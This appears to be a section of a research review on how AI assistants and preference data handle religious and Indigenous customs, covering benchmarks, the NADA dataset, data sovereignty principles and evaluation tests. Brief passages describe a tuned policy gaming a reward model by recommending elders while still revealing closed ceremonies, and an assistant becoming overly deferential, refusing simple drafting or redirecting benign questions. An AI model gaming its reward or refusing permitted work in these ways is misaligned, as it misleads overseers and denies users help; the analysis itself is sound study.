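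Twenty-seven models answered each question once, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the answers. Any reference to a religious idea, practice or leader earned full credit, but the average score was only 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

The choice of questions lowers that figure, because the benchmark keeps only the 150 of 343 questions on which the models' answers and people's expectations differed most. If the models had mentioned religion in 30% of their answers to the other 193, for example, the average over all 343 would have been

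(150 × 0.084 + 193 × 0.30) / 343 ≈ 0.21

So 0.084 says little about everyday questions in general.

The correlation between human expectations and model answers is more informative because it covers all 343 questions. It was 0.257, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so models were only slightly more likely to mention religion when people expected it more. The correlation may be weak partly because the ratings stayed close to 3 ("maybe") on a five-point scale in every category of question. A narrow range of ratings tends to weaken a correlation.

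The 1,125 respondents, all in the United States, were told the questions might come up "between two ordinary people", so they weren't rating AI answers either. Someone who expects a neighbour to mention God may not want software to do so. Respondents who were more religious expected more religion, but even non-religious respondents gave moderate ratings.

Because any mention earns full credit, the benchmark also doesn't test whether the advice is good, as Wingate and colleagues acknowledge. If a user asked how to comfort a bereaved Jewish colleague, an answer suggesting lilies and a Mass for the dead would score 1, while one suggesting a home-delivered meal without giving a reason would score 0, even though it follows the custom.

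Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as philosophy, mentioning it more readily for abstract questions about death or truth than for practical troubles such as a failing marriage. But one passage in their paper lists grief and happiness among the themes where models mentioned religion most, and another lists both among the themes where they mentioned it least. The passages may describe different sets of questions. Until this is resolved, the finding that models rarely mention religion overall is better supported than the contrast between abstract and practical questions.

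### Advice on changing religion

An assistant that discusses religion may not treat all religions alike. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) sent 20 models messages from an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The study used 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism, and each model received one message for each possible switch from one to another, or 182 (14 × 13) in total. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

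For each category, the researchers subtracted the average rating for leaving from the average rating for joining. If models averaged 5 when someone wanted to become Catholic and 4 when a Catholic wanted to leave, Catholicism would score +1. Across the 20 models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism scored highest, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism scored lowest. The odds of a model encouraging someone to join were 67% lower for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for the Catholic Church.

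Individual models differed widely from these averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of religion, and the other models tended to encourage it.

Every model showed some asymmetry, but random variation alone would produce a figure above zero because the measure averages the size of the differences and ignores their direction. The stronger evidence is that the patterns persisted when the researchers reworded the message and repeated the trials. Six people also rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4's ratings were within a point of their consensus 88% of the time.

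Israelsen and colleagues don't assume that an asymmetry is a bias. A model that correctly applied the relevant norms would produce some asymmetries. Rabbis traditionally discourage would-be converts at first, so an answer urging caution about becoming Jewish may be following a norm. Claude Sonnet warned a Jewish user that former Jehovah's Witnesses report that leaving was psychologically very hard, which is useful to know before joining. Conversely, a model could treat all 14 categories identically and still be unhelpful, by giving every user the same uninformative reply.

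Whether a person can combine two religions also depends on which two. Gemini told a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í Faith that the change would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". Many Hindus would find that acceptable, but most Muslims would not accept the same answer to a user leaving Islam for Hinduism.

### Adding "in Christianity"

A few words of religious context can greatly change a model's answer. Graham and Noble (2026) scored 46 models for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian network, in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*. One question was whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully consents, and another version asked whether it is wrong "in Christianity". Across the ethics questions, the average score was 2.3 out of 5 without the Christian context and 3.9 with it.

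Graham and Noble don't expect secular companies' models to give Christian answers unless a user asks for them. The 1.6-point rise after adding "in Christianity" to the questions suggests that the models can describe Christian ethics when asked, but it doesn't show that their answers without the phrase are faulty. The phrase changes the question from what is right to what a religion teaches, and any model that distinguished the two would score higher. The marking also reflects an evangelical organisation's view of Christian ethics, so a Catholic or Orthodox panel might have given different scores.

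### Where the patterns might come from

Wingate, Israelsen, Graham and their colleagues all tested finished assistants. Their results don't show that preference data caused the silence or the asymmetries.

Israelsen and colleagues suppose that post-training plays a crucial role, because the models differ so much. Differences between models, including how each one treated particular religions, accounted for 36% of the variation in ratings. But companies also pretrain their models on different text, and Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma had different leanings before any reward training. Example answers and written principles could also contribute to the differences.

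Preference data could nearly eliminate mentions of religion even without a coverage gap. Suppose a starting model mentions religion in half its answers about grief, and annotators compare answers that differ only in that mention. If 60% prefer the answer without it, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the fully trained policy would mention religion in fewer than 2% of its answers. The annotators who made up that 60% might all have understood the religious answer and only mildly preferred the other one.

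To trace the cause, researchers would need to inspect the preference data or compare the same model before and after tuning on it. Academics can rarely do either with commercial models, but they can train their own.

### An Islamic dataset written by scholars

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) introduces NADA (Normative Alignment Data), an Arabic and English dataset that follows a framework drawing on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven scholars in three teams built the dataset over about a year.

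A scholar entered a question, read answers from three models side by side, and marked each as great, acceptable or unacceptable. The team kept the question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. The scholars then wrote a good answer, edited a model's answer or adapted material from other sources. This produced 2,782 demonstrations, each a question with an answer for the model to imitate. Pairing good answers with unacceptable ones gave 5,386 preference pairs.

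The method deals with two common causes of coverage gaps by having people with relevant training judge the answers and letting them supply a good answer when no model had written one. The preferred answer came from an expert in 91% of the pairs.

The framework also requires answers to distinguish positions with broad consensus from majority and minority views. An answer may decline to recommend anything where Islamic sources leave people free to choose. But the teams dropped a small number of examples on which reviewers couldn't agree, so some of the hardest cases are missing.

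Sencar and colleagues added NADA to the data for training a small model based on Google's Gemma 3. Its demonstrations made up only about one in a thousand of all the demonstrations, and its pairs just under 3% of all the pairs. The three team leaders then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. The results, as percentages of their judgements, were:

| Models compared | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both inadequate |
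|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and demonstrations | 14.4 | 51.3 | 19.8 | 14.4 |
| Baseline and demonstrations plus pairs | 12.7 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 18.8 |
| Demonstrations and demonstrations plus pairs | 20.9 | 28.0 | 36.4 | 14.7 |

The demonstrations made a large difference, while adding the preference pairs made a small, statistically insignificant one (p = 0.166). Bhatia and colleagues had likewise found that models' positions on political topics changed most when the models learned from example answers.

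Preference pairs may still be able to teach religious norms. Most of the preferred answers were expert answers like those the model had already learned to imitate, so the pairs may have added little. The researchers didn't train a model on the pairs alone, which would have shown their separate effect.

The three judges had also developed the framework, supervised the data and written the test questions. Each favoured the NADA models over the baseline overall, but they often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement was 0.142 overall and only 0.036 when they compared the two NADA models, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

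Answer length also complicates the comparison. The NADA models wrote about 340 words per answer, compared with 152 for the baseline, and longer answers tended to win. Some of the extra length is probably what the scholars wanted, since explaining where schools of law differ takes more words. The judges may also have preferred longer answers simply because they were longer.

The training seems to have produced the gain by changing how the model used its existing knowledge, rather than by adding to it. On a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge, the baseline scored 74.2% and both NADA models scored 74.0%.

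### Scholars or believers?

Sencar and colleagues say that NADA isn't meant to represent the range of opinion among Muslims. The preferences of a religion's members can be quite different from what its scholars consider correct.

The Catholic Church teaches that contraception is wrong, yet many practising Catholics use it. A theologian is a good judge of an answer about what the Church teaches, but Catholic couples are probably better judges of an answer about how other couples deal with that teaching.

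Believers can also be wrong about their own religion. A diabetic man may think he must fast during Ramadan whatever the risk, and his friends may think the same. If they annotated the preference data, their shared mistake would look like a consensus.

Scholars overlook different things. In NADA, 42% of the questions were about theological and religious issues and 7% were about culture and lifestyle. More than a third of one team's questions dealt with misconceptions about Islam. A scholar of Islam often hears such questions, but a school cook with Muslim pupils would probably have asked about other things.

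For advice on religious practice, developers could have scholars check an answer's doctrine and ordinary believers judge whether the advice would work in their lives. They should record who made each judgement. If the two groups' choices are pooled without this record, a reward model can't separate what the Catholic Church teaches about contraception from what Catholics do.

### Is a secular answer neutral?

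People disagree about what an assistant should do when the user hasn't mentioned religion. One option is to leave religion out, since people of any faith or none can use advice about sleep, therapy or how to apologise, and anyone who wants a religious view can ask for one. Wingate and colleagues accept that companies may reasonably fear that mentioning religion more often would feel like proselytising. A suggestion to see a pastor could also distress someone who has left a strict religious community.

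There is some reason to worry about undue influence. Israelsen and colleagues examined six models closely, counting answers that strongly encouraged or discouraged a change of religion. For five of the 14 categories, at least five of the six models gave such answers 10% of the time or more.

Wingate and colleagues argue, by contrast, that secularism isn't necessarily neutral and that silence about religion gently erases it from public conversation. An assistant that suggests a therapist, a friend and a mentor, but no religious source of help, has already favored some kinds of help over others. Team member Paul Martens of Baylor University wants models to reflect "the deepest concerns of people of faith" (Deseret News, 2026). He says such people are the vast majority of the world's population.

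But that majority belongs to many religions. If a user feels guilty about the past year, an answer that mentions only confession favours Christians. One that also covers Yom Kippur, Islamic repentance and karma would be long and mostly irrelevant to any one reader.

Leaving religious practice out of an answer also harms some people more than others. A devout Catholic who feels guilty already knows about confession, so an answer that omits it fails to recognize her faith but doesn't deprive her of information. Someone ordering flowers for a shiva may not know that flowers aren't customary in Jewish mourning, and will make a mistake if the answer doesn't mention it.

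Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the AllFaith researchers want assistants to recognise when religion is relevant without assuming the user wants it. This is a sensible aim, but a survey of Americans can't show how often religion is relevant elsewhere. People in Lagos and Prague would probably expect different answers to the same question about grief.

The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* proposes that an assistant answer questions about each tradition from the consensus of its adherents and invite further discussion of other views. This approach is hard to apply to one of the benchmark's test questions, "Who is Jesus?", because the wording doesn't indicate which tradition's consensus to use. Christians broadly agree that Jesus is the son of God, while Muslims broadly agree that he is a prophet.

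An assistant could ask the user, which is one of the options Wingate and colleagues suggest. In the flowers example, "Does the family follow any mourning customs?" would be enough, and would help even if the assistant had never learned about shiva. Asking everyone about their faith would be tiresome, and could be dangerous for people in countries that punish leaving a religion. Asking about the customs that affect the task avoids most of that risk, because users don't have to reveal their beliefs.

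Once a user has made the religious context clear, staying neutral can also be a failure. Sencar and colleagues found that some models avoided questions that the Islamic framework could answer, while others introduced an Islamic perspective when the question was general. Preference data would need examples of both mistakes, or a model could learn to avoid one by making the other more often.

### Consulting religious leaders

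AI companies have begun to seek advice from religious leaders. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes a meeting in late March 2026 at which Anthropic discussed the principles behind Claude with around 15 religious thinkers. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Fauria reports that representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican.

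Anthropic's talks have mostly been about character rather than customs. Anthropic writes in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it wants to learn how good character forms, without aligning Claude with any one tradition. One experiment that grew out of the talks let Claude call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Neither the reminder nor the pause would give Claude a fact it lacked about a mourning custom.

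Olah (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, told an audience at the Vatican that leaders across faith and cultural traditions shared a deep conviction that AI must go well. People can agree on this without agreeing on any particular norm.

Critics doubt that companies can combine religious teachings into one moral outlook. Fauria quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. But traditions contradict one another. For example, many Hindus avoid beef, while Muslims avoid pork, and averaging the two rules would not help someone decide what to cook for a guest.

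Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's independent Oversight Board, told Fauria that mixing traditions could erase what is distinctive about each or favour Western religions. He accepts that people in living traditions learn from outsiders, but says they do so gradually and on their own terms.

Some people suspect the companies of "ethics washing", or borrowing religion's moral seriousness to improve their image. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who took part in Anthropic's meetings, told Scientific American that the company seemed sincere. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended another meeting, told Fauria that Anthropic's rigour impressed her. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may make more sense to judge companies by their actions and business incentives than by their intentions.

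By Véliz's standard, what matters is whether the advice changes how models behave. Green recalled that people at his meeting listened with interest but weren't sure what to do with the information. One practical step would be to show religious leaders pairs of real answers, much as the STELA researchers showed answers to their discussion groups, and record which answers the leaders would choose and why.

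## Indigenous customs

The United Nations (2026) counts more than 476 million Indigenous people, about 6% of humanity, in thousands of communities. One meeting, like Anthropic's with about 15 religious thinkers, could not include someone from every Indigenous people. If there were 5,000 peoples, the average one would have about 95,000 members, and a random sample of annotators would almost certainly include none of them.

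Norms differ between Indigenous peoples, and even advice about vocabulary may hold for one people and not for another. According to the Australian Government Style Manual's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples*, calling the beliefs of Australia's First Nations "myths" or "legends" belittles them. But Anton Treuer, a professor of Ojibwe language and culture in Minnesota, uses the phrase "winter legends" in The Independent's *Only-in-winter stories pass on Ojibwe spiritual teachings*. A reward model that learned from Australian annotators to penalise the word "legends" would also penalise an answer that used Treuer's phrase.

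### Place, kinship and season

After a death, many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities stop saying the dead person's name. Services Australia's *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander naming conventions*, a guide for government staff, explains that other people with the same name generally have to change it, and that people may also stop using everyday words that sound like it. One visiting official asked who was going to put on the billy, a can for boiling water, and met an uneasy silence because someone called Billy had recently been killed there. In the Kimberley in north-western Australia, a community couldn't call a car jack a "jack" after a death.

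The length of this silence and the substitute name both vary from place to place. People in parts of the Northern Territory say "Kumunji", while people around Kalgoorlie in Western Australia say "Kumanoo", and someone from another area may recognise neither. Services Australia warns that in many communities staff shouldn't ask close relatives to discuss the name or write it down. Some communities now accept the use of a dead person's name or photograph and others accept neither, so the Style Manual advises asking the family.

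Suppose someone asks a model for a tribute to an Aboriginal colleague who died last week. One draft uses her name in every paragraph, while another leaves it out and suggests asking her family how they would like people to refer to her. Many annotators would find the first draft warmer, and in some communities using her name would be fine.

Other norms depend on the time of year. The Diné, or Navajo, tell creation stories only in winter, a teacher at a Navajo school told Benallie, a reporter for the Indigenous news outlet ICT. On *Coyote Stories*, a page about Navajo books and recordings, San Juan School District asks readers to use the stories only from October to February.

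A preference record holds a question and two answers but usually no date. Suppose Diné annotators work evenly through the year, comparing an answer that tells a Coyote story with one that explains why the story must wait for winter. All of them follow the norm, so they choose the story in five months and the explanation in seven. The fitted reward then favours waiting by

ln(7 / 5) ≈ 0.34

in January as well as in July. With a penalty weight of 0.1, and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the fully tuned policy would tell the story only about 3% of the time, even in midwinter. The annotators agreed perfectly, but the reward model treats their choices as a disagreement.

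Adding the date to the question would fix this example, but it wouldn't be enough for the Ojibwe rule, which Treuer describes in terms of snow on the ground, sleeping bears and departed birds. The user could also add place and kinship, but only if they know that these matter.

### Knowledge that isn't for everyone

Treuer told Benallie that Ojibwe people openly share how to snare a rabbit or tap a maple tree, but don't publicly share how to perform a ceremony, the prayers, or certain sacred stories. Most elders have wanted the recorder off before telling winter stories because they couldn't trust everyone to keep the stories to winter. A few have allowed recording as long as listeners know the rule. Permission to include a story in a dataset can therefore depend on which elder told it.

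If a ceremony is closed to outsiders, it may be appropriate for a preference dataset to contain no comparisons about it, so their absence is not necessarily a coverage gap.

Rejected answers can also expose material that the training is meant to protect. To teach a reward model that an answer shouldn't reveal a prayer, a developer would normally pair a discreet answer with one that reveals it, so everyone with a copy of the dataset could read the prayer. The developer could write a fake prayer instead, but that could also cause hurt. The Style Manual describes the hurt that people cause when they put ancestral beings such as the Rainbow Serpent into fiction without permission.

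A dataset could include a rule that protects private knowledge without including the knowledge itself. For example, Treuer was willing to tell a reporter that some Ojibwe prayers are private. Some communities may want to keep even the existence of a ceremony private. The UN article argues that AI systems must allow for knowledge that people share only under community protocols and knowledge that nobody should digitise at all.

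### A speech at a funeral

A user is going to a *tangihanga*, a Māori funeral, with a group from work who have asked him to say a few words, and he asks when he should stand up. According to one answer, the hosts speak first and then all the visitors, and the answer includes a short speech for him to read out. According to the other, the people of that *marae* (a Māori meeting ground) decide the order, his group needs to choose who speaks for it, and he should ask both before preparing anything.

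The first answer describes a real custom, which Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, calls *pāeke*. But in tribes that trace their descent to the Te Arawa and Tainui canoes, hosts and visitors mostly take turns. In Whanganui, where *pāeke* is usual, a visiting party at a *tangihanga* is expected to speak first.

The user may also be the wrong person to speak. Speakers are generally men, though the East Coast of the North Island has had renowned women orators. In many tribes a son wouldn't speak while his father was present. Many marae allow speeches only in the Māori language, and the hosts may ask someone who uses English to stop. Te Ara advises asking the local people what they expect.

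An annotator who has never visited a marae would probably prefer the first answer because it is specific and complete, and its speech saves the user some work.

*The Cultures That Calibrate AI* (Gattupalli, 2026) gives the example of a model answering a question about land governance. It argues that raters reward a clean three-paragraph summary, while an answer that first establishes who in the community has authority to speak looks incomplete or evasive to them. After enough such judgements, the model learns to treat asking about authority as a failure to communicate.

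The essay argues this but reports no ratings, and it gives no sources for its other examples, such as tutoring software that marks down oral knowledge for lacking citations. *CRISP* offers some indirect support. General-purpose reward models there usually ranked definite answers above vague ones, and an answer that sends the user to someone else could easily look vague. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of AI benchmarks, concludes that Arena, where users vote between models' answers, treats the preferences of mostly English-speaking early adopters as a measure of general quality. The audit didn't test how voters treat answers about authority either.

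A direct test would take relatively few resources. Researchers could write pairs of answers of equal length and warmth that differ only in whether they defer to a community, then compare the choices of community members and outsiders.

The annotators may also have a point, because the second answer doesn't explain what usually happens. A better answer would describe both speaking orders, warn that local rules differ and offer to draft a message to the hosts. Members and outsiders might both choose that answer if someone had written it. No such compromise exists for a closed ceremony, because the community wants to keep private the detail that would please an outsider.

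### Who governs the data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, use and sharing of data about them and their knowledge. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) traces the term "data sovereignty" to cloud computing, where it means that data is subject to the law of the country it is stored in. The Indigenous movement holds instead that data should be subject to the laws and protocols of the people it comes from. Hudson co-wrote the movement's best-known principles.

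In the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which are unrelated to the CARE preference dataset, the letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The drafters met in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. They wanted to balance the open-data movement's FAIR principles, which make data easier to find and reuse but do not address who has power over it. The ELOKA project's summary lists "for future use" among the ethical considerations, which matters for labels that developers may reuse for years.

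The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls CARE a minimum standard and says that a people's own rules, where they exist, come first. The alliance also wants organisations to apply CARE to data they have already collected.

The OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) date from a 1998 meeting about a health survey in Canada. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains that a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns their personal information. Possession means physical control of the data, which allows the community to enforce its ownership. The centre stresses that these are First Nations principles, not general Indigenous ones, and that each Nation may interpret them differently.

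Free, prior and informed consent comes from the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Under Article 19, as the Native American Rights Fund summarises it, states must obtain this consent before adopting measures that may affect Indigenous peoples. The duty falls on states, so it doesn't directly govern how an AI company collects preferences. Article 31 is more relevant because it gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their heritage and traditional knowledge, as quoted in Global InCH's *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*.

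The newest framework is a technical standard from the engineers' organisation IEEE. *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (IEEE 2890-2025) sets out common parameters for recording where such data comes from. In the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process…* (2025), Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group, calls provenance a first step towards control. The standard counts machines and algorithms as "data actors" but makes the people in charge responsible for what these actors do with the data.

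### Applying the principles to preference data

The drafters of OCAP and CARE weren't thinking about chat assistants, so applying their principles to preference data takes some interpretation. A plausible reading is:

| Framework | Who recruits annotators | Who owns the labels | Who may withdraw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE Principles | The people's own institutions, or a developer working under their rules | The people has authority over them, whoever stores them | The people, which also decides on new uses |
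| OCAP | The First Nation controls recruitment | The First Nation, collectively, and it holds the files | The First Nation |
| Free, prior and informed consent | Nobody, until the community has agreed | The agreement has to settle this | The community, if consent covers the whole life of the system |
| IEEE 2890-2025 | Outside its stated scope | Outside its stated scope | Outside its stated scope, but provenance records help find the labels |

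In commercial annotation, an individual signs up on a platform, accepts its terms and gives the company her judgements. Under OCAP, a First Nations woman couldn't sign away her community's knowledge this way, because it isn't hers alone.

It is unclear which of an Indigenous annotator's judgements count as her community's. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* defines Indigenous data as all data about Indigenous peoples, from them or from their territories. Taken literally, that would include her choice between two pieces of computer code. A developer and a Nation could agree to treat only some questions as collective, such as those about customs, land or language, but they would have to decide which ones before labelling began.

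They would also have to decide who can agree on the community's behalf. The teacher Benallie interviewed said that Diné ceremonies vary between families, clans and parts of the reservation. A tribal government could approve a project, but its approval wouldn't show which family's practice the labels should follow.

Letting people withdraw their labels is the hardest requirement to meet. The developer can find the labels only if there are provenance records. Deleting them from the dataset does not remove their effect on reward models already trained on them, or on policies tuned with those models' scores, so the developer would have to retrain all of these models. If those reward models had also been used to label other datasets, as reward models were for much of the Skywork data, the developer would have to check those datasets too.

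A community could keep more control by hosting the reward model on its own server. The developer would send candidate answers to the server and get back only scores. The community would keep the preference labels and could stop the service at any time. Anyone with enough scores could still train a copy of the reward model, so the community's contract with the developer would have to forbid that.

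These principles also limit what outsiders can check. Researchers could count the Muslims in PRISM because its makers published the data. A First Nation that keeps its comparisons private might publish only the number of comparisons and the subjects they cover, and an outside auditor would have to trust those figures.

### Has anyone built such a dataset?

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no preference dataset or reward-model test built with an Indigenous people. One may exist in private, since a community that follows these principles might not want to publish it. The wider field is also small. Sapignoli and Hudson cite a review that found 53 papers on Indigenous peoples and AI from 2013 to 2023, six of which were Indigenous-led.

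The closest work has other aims. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes AI auditing tools that researchers designed with educators in Hawaiʻi, on the grounds that auditors without the relevant cultural knowledge often miss harms. In *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) worked with Inuit partners to develop a taxonomy covering nine areas, such as food and governance, and used it to find references to Indigenous knowledge in 417 documents about the Canadian Arctic. In one check, an expert accepted about 95% of the items reviewed, but the reviewers were specialists who work closely with Indigenous communities, and the communities themselves have yet to validate the results. The software finds passages about Inuit knowledge but doesn't predict which of two answers an Inuk would prefer.

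Work on the taxonomy began with a workshop in January 2024 and lasted until December 2025. By the time it started, the research group had already worked with an Inuit heritage society for more than a decade. A developer couldn't add something similar in the last few weeks before a release.

### Taking part, building separately or refusing

Some Indigenous technologists want their peoples to take part in general AI models. Whether or not they do, people will ask those models about Indigenous customs, and the answers will come from what outsiders have written. The Indigenous Data Alliance's *It's Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026) treats participation in AI as unavoidable, though it recommends small offline models and safer data storage more than labelling for large companies. In BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, Michael Running Wolf, who co-founded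 an Indigenous languages programme at the Montreal institute Mila, acknowledged the industry's exploitative record. He still wants more Indigenous people in the field, as long as they don't have to "contort" themselves to fit it.

Te Taka Keegan, who led the development of Google's Māori-language interface, thinks that building a generative model entirely for Māori would be too expensive. According to Sapignoli and Hudson, he proposes adapting a general model and giving it controlled access to knowledge in Māori-run repositories. He also warns that models which learn and distribute a language without Indigenous oversight displace the authority of the people who protected it. By that argument, even an accurate answer can do harm if people start asking the assistant instead of the elders.

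Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, used community recordings to build its own speech recognition and a transcription service. In ten days, about 2,500 contributors recorded more than 200,000 phrases, which gave 300 hours of labelled speech. Azin and colleagues report that Te Hiku turned down companies that wanted to buy its recordings. Its Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, restricts use of the data to purposes that benefit Māori. The license also covers models derived from the data, so a company couldn't avoid the terms by training on the recordings and then discarding them.

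Te Hiku recruited more people than the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI used for InstructGPT, so a trusted local organisation can clearly recruit on a larger scale than some commercial projects. But its contributors read phrases aloud, which is much easier than judging advice about a funeral, and speakers can usually agree on the words in a recording. Te Hiku's success is good evidence about recruitment and ownership, but weaker evidence that a community could agree on the better answer in thousands of comparisons.

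Community-owned models also don't change the general assistants. A Māori speaker might use Te Hiku's tools, but the office worker preparing his funeral speech would still ask ChatGPT. Sapignoli and Hudson add that Indigenous projects depend on outside infrastructure and often have to change their plans to suit research funders.

Some communities reject AI altogether. Sapignoli and Hudson treat this as a legitimate choice, particularly where people see AI as reinforcing discrimination or exploitation. *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), a study of Hawaiian educators, conveys strong distrust in its title but favours AI that communities help to create.

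Indigenous communities have good historical reasons to refuse to provide preference labels. The First Nations Information Governance Centre mentions the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona, whose members gave blood for a diabetes study in the 1990s. Scientists later used the blood in unrelated studies. Developers can reuse preference labels in a similar way, by training any number of later models on them.

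If an Indigenous community refuses to supply preference labels, a developer should record the refusal rather than treat it as missing data to collect in the next recruitment drive. Refusing doesn't stop an assistant from answering questions about the community's customs, however. Books and recordings that outsiders made without consent are already online, where companies can collect them for training. If nobody supplies preferences about those customs, the assistant will probably answer from these sources.

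### Rewarding deference

One response is to reward the assistant for referring users to the right authority, which keeps the knowledge itself out of the preference data. This would also take far fewer comparisons than covering every custom. Collecting 500 judgements on each of ten norms for 5,000 peoples would take 25 million comparisons, about 18 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2. A few thousand might be enough for a reward model to learn to favour such referrals in general.

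The Style Manual distinguishes a Welcome to Country, a ceremony that a local traditional owner performs, from an Acknowledgement of Country, which anyone may give. A good test case is a manager who asks for a Welcome to read out at a staff conference. The assistant should explain that a local traditional owner must give the Welcome, suggest inviting one, and offer to draft an Acknowledgement for the manager. A single comparison could reward all three parts of this response without recording anything private.

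The approach can easily make an assistant too deferential. If annotators reward deference whenever a question mentions an Indigenous people, the assistant may refuse to draft the Acknowledgement, or tell someone who asks how to tap a maple tree to consult an elder. The training data would need as many pairs that favour a helpful answer as pairs that favour deference, and community members would have to say which questions the assistant may answer.

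The policy could also learn to recommend consulting local elders while still revealing restricted knowledge. If the reward model adds a point for that recommendation, the policy can earn the point in the first sentence of an answer and describe a closed ceremony in the second. To prevent this, annotators would need pairs in which both answers recommend consulting elders but only one reveals the ceremony, which again raises the problem of what to put in the rejected answer.

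An assistant that defers to the community assumes that the user is an outsider with someone to ask. A Māori elder preparing her own speech doesn't need advice to consult an elder. In Australia, past governments forcibly moved many Indigenous people away from their communities, and a descendant may be using the assistant because the family has lost touch. Being told to ask their community would be painful. The name of a land council or another local organisation would be more useful, but the assistant would need to have that information.

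Members of an Indigenous community may also disagree about who has authority. The Māori lawyer Moana Jackson asked that women be allowed to speak from the *paepae*, the speakers' bench, at his funeral. Ngahiwi Tomoana, who chaired Jackson's tribe, Ngāti Kahungunu, told Te Ao Māori News that he knew many would object. In evidence published by the Waitangi Tribunal, one witness said that the women of Waitaha, an early South Island people, once gave the speeches, and that men took over after other tribes arrived. If a young woman asks how to challenge her elders' ruling and an assistant tells her to follow it, the assistant has taken a side.

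Finally, some communities and agencies publish a norm because they want outsiders to follow it. A government officer who is about to phone a bereaved family in the Kimberley needs to know that saying the dead man's name could cause distress. If the assistant tells her only that customs vary and that she should ask the family, she may say his name at the start of the call, before she has asked.

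## Evaluations that can detect a gap

If an assistant's bad advice leads an officer to say a dead man's name to his family, whose custom is to avoid it, the developer learns that something failed but not where. Annotators may never have judged a question about the custom, or the reward model may rank such answers correctly but tuning barely changed the policy. Different tests can distinguish between these possibilities.

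### What each test can reveal

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of annotators | Whether people who know the norm took part | Whether they ever judged a question about it |
| Audit of prompts and candidate answers | Whether any two answers differed on the norm | Whether the reward model learned the norm from other text |
| Reward-model accuracy by community | Whether the model ranks answers as members would | Why it fails |
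| Controlled pairs that differ only in the norm | Whether the norm itself changes the score | Whether the policy ever writes such answers |
| Best-of-N and training trials | What the reward does to the answers users see | Whether missing preference data caused the change |
| Open-ended questions to the finished assistant | What a user receives | Which stage of training produced it |

Only the two kinds of audit can establish a coverage gap. Reading a random sample is a slow way to do it. If an auditor reads 1,000 random comparisons and finds none about shiva, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 480 comparisons in a dataset of 160,000. Searching for the word "shiva" is quicker, but it misses comparisons where the user asks only where to order flowers for a bereaved colleague. An auditor should also search for situations, such as funerals and condolence gifts,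 and have someone who knows the custom read the results.

CRISP's appropriate and opposite answers are controlled pairs. A good test also needs questions to which the norm does not apply, because otherwise a reward model could pass by favouring any answer that mentions a custom. Similarly, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that the reward models that avoided stereotypes most strictly also preferred irrelevant answers to coherent ones that contained a stereotype. They would have scored very well on a test that measured only avoidance.

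A reward model can succeed in a best-of-N trial only when the candidates include a good answer. If a policy follows a custom in 5% of its answers, a set of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one good answer, so even a perfect reward model would succeed only 56% of the time. Testers should report this maximum next to the result. They should also use candidates from several language models, as did Yuan and colleagues, who found that their cultural reward models kept their advantage whichever model had written the answers.

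### CARB

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), the best-known multilingual test of reward models, uses about 2,870 comparisons in 23 languages to test chat, safety, reasoning and translation, but not culture. Reward models did better in English than in other languages, and their preferences could change substantially from one language to the next. Most of the comparisons are translated from an English benchmark, so a model can do well in Arabic without having learned any Arab customs.

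Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can adapt to different users. They wrote four answers in different styles for each question, and the best of 24 reward models was 49% accurate on 1,097 test items. The result shows that reward models follow varied preferences poorly, but these preferences belong to individual users rather than communities.

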